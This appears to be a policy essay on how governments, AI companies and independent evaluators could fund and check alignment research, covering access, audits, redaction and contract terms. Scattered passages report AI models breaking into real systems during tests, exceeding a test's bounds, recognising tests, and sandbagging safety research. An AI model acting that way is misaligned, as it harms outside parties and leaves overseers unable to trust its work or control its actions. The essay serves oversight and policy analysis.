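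Researchers inside AI companies usually get the best access to models and computing power. In return, their employers choose the questions, control what they publish and can move them to other work. Foundations give outside researchers more freedom, perhaps as much as the early National Science Foundation did. But one foundation, which does not answer to voters, gives far more than any other known outside funder, so researchers it turns down have few other places to apply.

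### The companies own what researchers need to study

In 1945 the government had the money for research, but the scientists were at universities. AI companies now have plenty of money, the most capable models, the computers to run them and many of the people who understand them. A physicist with a Navy grant might have worried about pleasing the Navy but didn't need its permission to study atoms, whereas an alignment researcher funded by an AI company may also need the company's permission to study its models.

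Outside researchers can usually see only what a company's best model writes in reply to their questions. To look inside the model, they need its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, but companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret. Researchers can download and freely study the weights of other models, but their findings may not hold for more capable systems.

Companies also help to fund the outsiders who study them. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and said the money would not affect which projects were chosen, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. However, the application guidance lets each funder score proposals by its own criteria, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists an OpenAI board member, Zico Kolter, among the project's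 advisers. Nothing suggests that OpenAI steered any grants. The arrangement resembles the Health Effects Institute, which Guston admired for combining government and car industry money. An AI company, though, can refuse to let researchers examine its model, while anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust.

Free use of models creates a similar dependence, because researchers who rely on it have a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it. OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new biosecurity program, about seven times the budget of the Alignment Project. Such credits probably cost a company less than their face value.

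Even governments depend on the companies' cooperation to test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share those models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access is under threat. Independent evaluators such as METR, which reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2026, also depend on what a company agrees to show them.

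One advantage of company control is that a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic who finds a fault may be able to fix it in the next model, while a professor can only publish the finding and hope that the company acts on it. Customers also want models that follow instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fund much alignment research. Companies have less reason to fund research that might show a finished model is too dangerous to sell.

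### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

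1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, both during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on December 3. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

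Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The postwar government trusted scientists in much the same way, but it also paid for their research. None of the accord's four commitments includes money for alignment research, and each company will hire the auditor who examines it.

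An auditor also needs tests that work, since an audit that misses most problems may not be worth its price. Nobody knows what share of problems an alignment audit of an advanced AI model would catch. Alignment researchers are the ones to measure that share and improve the tests, and the accord leaves their funding to others.

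## What a public bargain for alignment research would have to settle

Governments could pay for better tests, and for alignment research in general, but few people have proposed terms. The most specific proposal is *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), by Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank. Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment, and suggested that 11 countries put 1 percent of their governments' research spending into a Global Alignment Fund. They could pool the money in an international laboratory, make grants separately, or give AI companies tax credits for alignment work. Fox expected little political resistance, since every government wants to prevent cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and a loss of control over AI.

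If research and development averages 3 percent of these countries' economies, the fund would receive about $3.6 billion a year. The American share would be about $1.9 billion, more than a fifth of the NSF's 2026 budget. Alignment researchers could not use that much quickly. Funding all of the Alignment Project's roughly 800 applicants at its average grant would have cost about $480 million. Much of the rest would have to go to computing or to newcomers, whom funders would find hard to judge. The U.S. government would also have trouble finding its share, since the president's science adviser said in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

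Other proposals are about evidence and access instead of money. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Nobody has combined such ideas into a complete bargain. Unattributed terms below are inferences from how governments have funded other research.

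### The parties and the promise

The postwar bargain had two parties, but a bargain for alignment research needs a third, because AI companies own the models that researchers need to study. Governments could leave the companies out and fund only work on models that anyone can download. This would protect researchers' independence, but the researchers might miss dangers that appear only in stronger systems. Or governments could include the companies, as the Health Effects Institute did with carmakers. The Alignment Project has started to do this. Its coalition includes Anthropic alongside public bodies and foundations, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that is also a member.

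In a three-way bargain, the government would provide money, researchers would provide findings, and companies would provide access and act on the findings. The main objection is that companies would have the most power, since they could withdraw access or hire the researchers. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress. That is a good reason to give outsiders votes on how the money is spent, as the Army did for breast cancer patients.

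It is harder to say what the public would get. Transformer quotes the British government's claim that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". Ministers can measure adoption, but people may adopt a system because they wrongly believe it is safe.

A promise to prevent disaster is closer to the purpose of the research, but it is almost impossible to check. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 1 percent each year, and good research would halve it. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 90 percent without the research and 95 percent with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be very weak evidence that the money had helped. Physicists in the 1950s had the same difficulty when they presented accelerators as insurance against a Soviet discovery.

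Researchers could instead promise to find out how dangerous AI systems are and how often safety tests miss problems. Fox points out that even a failed attempt to solve alignment would give policymakers important information. But taxpayers would be paying for safety, and a government might struggle to defend spending billions to learn that nobody knows how to make AI safe.

### Choosing questions and counting results

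A funder could let researchers choose their own questions, set a detailed mission, or name broad problems and leave the methods open. The Alignment Project chose the third approach. Sarewitz's case for missions is weaker for alignment than it was for jet engines, because a misaligned model may work very well for years.

Researchers who are completely free to choose their questions could favor ones that are easy to study on small models or that impress future employers. But a funder's list of problems may commit the field to ideas that turn out to be wrong. The funder could reduce that risk by reserving perhaps a fifth of its money for proposals that challenge the list.

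It would also have to decide which results count as progress before anyone knows whether alignment has succeeded.

| Intermediate result | Why it might count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A test finds faults that researchers planted in a model | It gives a measured detection rate | Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones |
| A theory correctly predicts how a model will behave after training | The researchers understand something about training | The theory may fail for larger models |
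| A model misbehaves less often in tests | Training may have improved it | It may recognize the tests, or training may have taught it to pass them |
| Investigators find more incidents | Monitoring has improved | The models may have become worse |
| A company adopts a new method | Someone can use the research | The company may want it because it makes the product more capable |

Planted faults and predictions are probably the best of these, because it is clear when a researcher has failed. A funder could require researchers to register predictions before the experiment, much as medical researchers register trials. Even then, success would show only that a method worked on the models and faults the researchers had tried.

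### Who checks the companies

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It also lists limitations, including that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

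Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review but did neither, and they changed no conclusions after hearing its comments. METR had more access when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025. It received other internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

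Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

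By then, Anthropic had offered better terms for future work. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic would not be able to veto publication of their risk analysis, as Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has also disclosed close social ties to the people it checks. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government.

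Gyges is right about authority. The point about friendship is less damaging, given how critical the October review was. But the scientists at Tufts who looked into Imanishi-Kari's data also seem to have judged it fairly, and outsiders could not have known that at the time. A public bargain could pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no company chose its own, and give them a legal right to see models and publish their conclusions. This would be a form of Guston's collaborative assurance. The main difficulty would be hiring, because anyone who can do this work well could probably earn far more at an AI company.

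Even a company that wants to find problems can miss them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes a search of about 141,000 records of security tests that found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

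The first search therefore caught three of the four known incidents, or 75 percent. The true rate could be lower, because both searches may have missed other incidents. The known incidents were also fairly easy to find, since a break-in leaves a record, and a model hiding its aims might leave much less evidence.

### When neither trust nor auditing is enough

In the earlier calculation, trust was cheaper than auditing when the price of an audit, c, exceeded the expected loss it would prevent, d × p × L. For an AI model, p is the chance that the model is dangerously misaligned, d is the share of dangerous models that audits catch, and the loss, L, may be catastrophic. With a loss that large, almost any audit is worth its price, but the dangerous models it misses may still leave too much risk.

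The decision needs a third option, which is to wait. Let B be the benefit of releasing the model now instead of later. Release makes sense only if the expected loss, plus the price of any audit, is less than B. In this made-up example, L is 1,000,000, c is 100 and B is 1,000.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Trust | Audit that catches 20% | Audit that catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 180 | 105 |
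| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 150 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,100 | 600 |

If the chance that a model is dangerous is 1 in 10,000, trust costs the least. At 1 in 100, the weak audit is worth buying because it costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 2,000. But the audit and the remaining expected loss still total 8,100, and the release is worth only 1,000. Since neither trust nor that audit is enough, the company should wait or limit what the model can do. To justify release, an audit would have to catch at least 91 percent of dangerous models.

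Nobody knows p, the chance of danger, and a weak audit does little to reveal it. If the chance was 1 percent before the audit, a clean result lowers it to about 0.8 percent with the weak audit and about 0.05 percent with the strong one. Experience doesn't help much either, because a funder may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe as it can from bad grants.

The company's own calculation may also differ from the public's, because it leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the company can lose no more than 10,000 before going bankrupt, a 1 in 100 chance of losing that much is an expected loss of 100, and releasing the model without an audit looks sensible to the company.

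Better tests could therefore be worth a great deal. In the example, raising the detection rate from 20 to 95 percent saves 7,500 for each model that a company would have released anyway at 1 in 100. If the company would have waited, the gain is only 400, because releasing now after a good audit is only that much better than waiting.

### Access, publication and ownership

Companies could continue to decide who studies their models, or governments could require access by law or in return for public contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, is a precedent for voluntary access. But under a voluntary system, a company with something to hide can decline, and such companies are the ones that most need outside study.

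The main objection to wider access is security. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic describes tests of its model Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was then its normal practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. If a specialist government body can make this mistake, a university department can too. Governments could instead pay for a few secure sites with their own computers, and researchers could travel to them as physicists travel to accelerators.

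Publication is harder to settle. President Reagan's 1985 rule was to classify dangerous research and leave the rest open, but an AI company's secrets are mostly commercial, and a finding that makes models safer may also help a competitor build stronger ones. Anthropic made a similar argument in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

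Details left out of a public report can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

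Cotra gives two good reasons to publish more. Companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, and outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one without seeing the evidence. Some redactions will still be justified, since helping every developer move faster could be dangerous. But a company profits from secrecy, so it should not make the final decision about what to redact. An independent referee could make that decision and set a date for releasing the redacted material.

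On ownership, a funder could let researchers patent their methods, as the Bayh-Dole Act does, or require them to make the methods free for anyone to use. Free use makes more sense, because a safety method protects the public best if every developer adopts it. Profit-sharing would be a poor fit for the same reason. Companies may refuse to join if the rule also covers their earlier inventions, as several did in 1941. One possible compromise, based on the wartime office's second patent clause, is to let the company keep ownership but give everyone a license for safety purposes.

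### How long the bargain lasts

Bush wanted to commit money for five years or more. The Alignment Project usually funds work for two years at most, and even that can be a long time in AI. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Researchers following a five-year plan written today might be studying obsolete models within a year, but those who have to reapply every few months will avoid hard problems.

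One solution is to commit money to research groups for five years and review their questions every six months. The wartime office did something similar with its short, renewable contracts. A funder risks committing to the wrong people, and in a young field it has little past work to judge them by.

Each side also needs to know when the other may leave. A government could end a grant for fraud, persistent failure to do the work, or a serious security breach, but not because a new minister dislikes the subject. It could provide the money at the start so that a later legislature cannot withhold it. The bargain could require companies to give a year's notice before withdrawing access and to explain publicly why they are doing so.

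Promises offer weak protection if a company can revise them alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports the criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A contract could also allow flexibility, but the other parties would have to agree to the change.

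### When AI systems do the research

The critics' list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Anthropic's figure that Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI development work. If AI systems also do much of the alignment research, the delegation problem gains another layer, because the government would rely on researchers who themselves rely on a system whose aims are in doubt.

Such a system might do poor work on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report considers a model that does this a little at a time across many tasks, so that no single failure looks suspicious. In November, *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks. Whatever the cause, a funder could mistake poor results for evidence that a problem is hard.

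AI could also make research so cheap that checking it becomes the main expense. A panel that can examine ten papers properly can't do the same for a thousand, and using AI reviewers raises the same question of trust. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Two models with similar training may share a fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people.

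Funders could favor results that are easier to check than to produce, such as mathematical proofs. They could also plant errors to measure how many the AI reviewers catch, and require reviewers built by different companies. None of this would help much with questions that depend on judgment, such as whether a list of possible dangers leaves out an important one.

### The case against a public bargain

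**Political capture.** Fox hoped that an emphasis on national security would keep alignment out of party politics. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, a movement with close ties to early funders of alignment research, for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a campaign group opposed to AI regulation had started with more than $100 million for that year's elections, and that groups favoring AI safety had since become major funders. Whoever won would have an obvious motive to take control of a public alignment program.

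The government might also acquire a stake in the companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes President Trump's interest in partial public ownership. A government with shares in an AI company would lose money if its researchers found the company's best model too dangerous to sell. Funding from several countries and a board with fixed terms would reduce the danger of capture, though the firing of the National Science Board suggests that fixed terms need strong legal protection.

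Governments take months to award grants and longer to pass laws, while companies release new models several times a year. Private funders can move faster, which is a good reason to keep them but a weaker reason to do without public money, because some of the work, such as building secure laboratories and training researchers, takes years whoever pays for it.

**Subsidy.** If $100 million in public money led AI companies to cut their own alignment spending by $60 million, the public would get only $40 million of extra research. Tax credits are especially vulnerable because a company could relabel product development as alignment. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) raises a related suspicion that AI companies may want public ownership as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

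A levy on the companies could pay for the program instead, and an independent body could choose the projects. That body could fund work that companies have little reason to fund themselves, such as tests that might stop a release. Amodei cites Anthropic's recent contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund as evidence of good faith, but companies would have to pay a levy whatever their intentions.

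**Speeding up AI development.** Research that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful, and may encourage companies to build stronger models sooner. Nobody has a complete answer to this problem. A funder could ask whether a project would still be worth doing if no company could sell the result, which favors work on detecting danger over work on improving behavior. But companies can also use better tests to find what to fix, which may help them release the next model sooner.

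### Two possible bargains

The two sketches below each cost $200 million a year. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Term | Trust-based bargain | Audited bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $5 million a year for each of 40 groups | $100 million for projects, $60 million for evaluators, $40 million for secure computing |
| Length | Seven years | 18-month stages, with renewal for good work |
| Questions | Researchers choose | The funder names problems, with a fifth of project money outside the list |
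| Checking | Peer review at the start and in year five | Registered predictions, planted faults and repeated experiments |
| Companies | Offer access if they wish | Must give evaluators access, by law |
| Publication | Researchers decide | Open by default, with an independent referee for redactions |
| Ownership | Researchers may patent | Free license for safety uses |
| Ending | Only for fraud | For stated causes, with money to finish current experiments |

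Suppose a research group suspects that a common training method teaches models to behave well only during tests. Under the trust-based bargain, the group could work on the idea for four years without results and still succeed in the fifth. But it might never learn whether the newest commercial model had the fault, because the company could refuse access. Under the audited bargain, evaluators could examine that model within weeks, provided they knew what to look for. The group's research might have told them, but the group could easily have lost its funding at the first 18-month review.

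The trust-based terms therefore suit exploratory research, where failure usually means a wasted grant. They are a bad way to decide whether a particular model is safe, because a mistake could do far more harm than losing the program's whole budget. A government could give researchers long grants and evaluators legal powers, but it would have to divide the money between them without knowing which need was greater.

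The audited bargain would also need a rule for inconclusive results. With today's tests, evaluators often won't be able to tell whether a model is dangerous, and a company could treat their uncertainty as permission to release it. Requiring the company to wait would cost it money even in the many cases where the model was safe.
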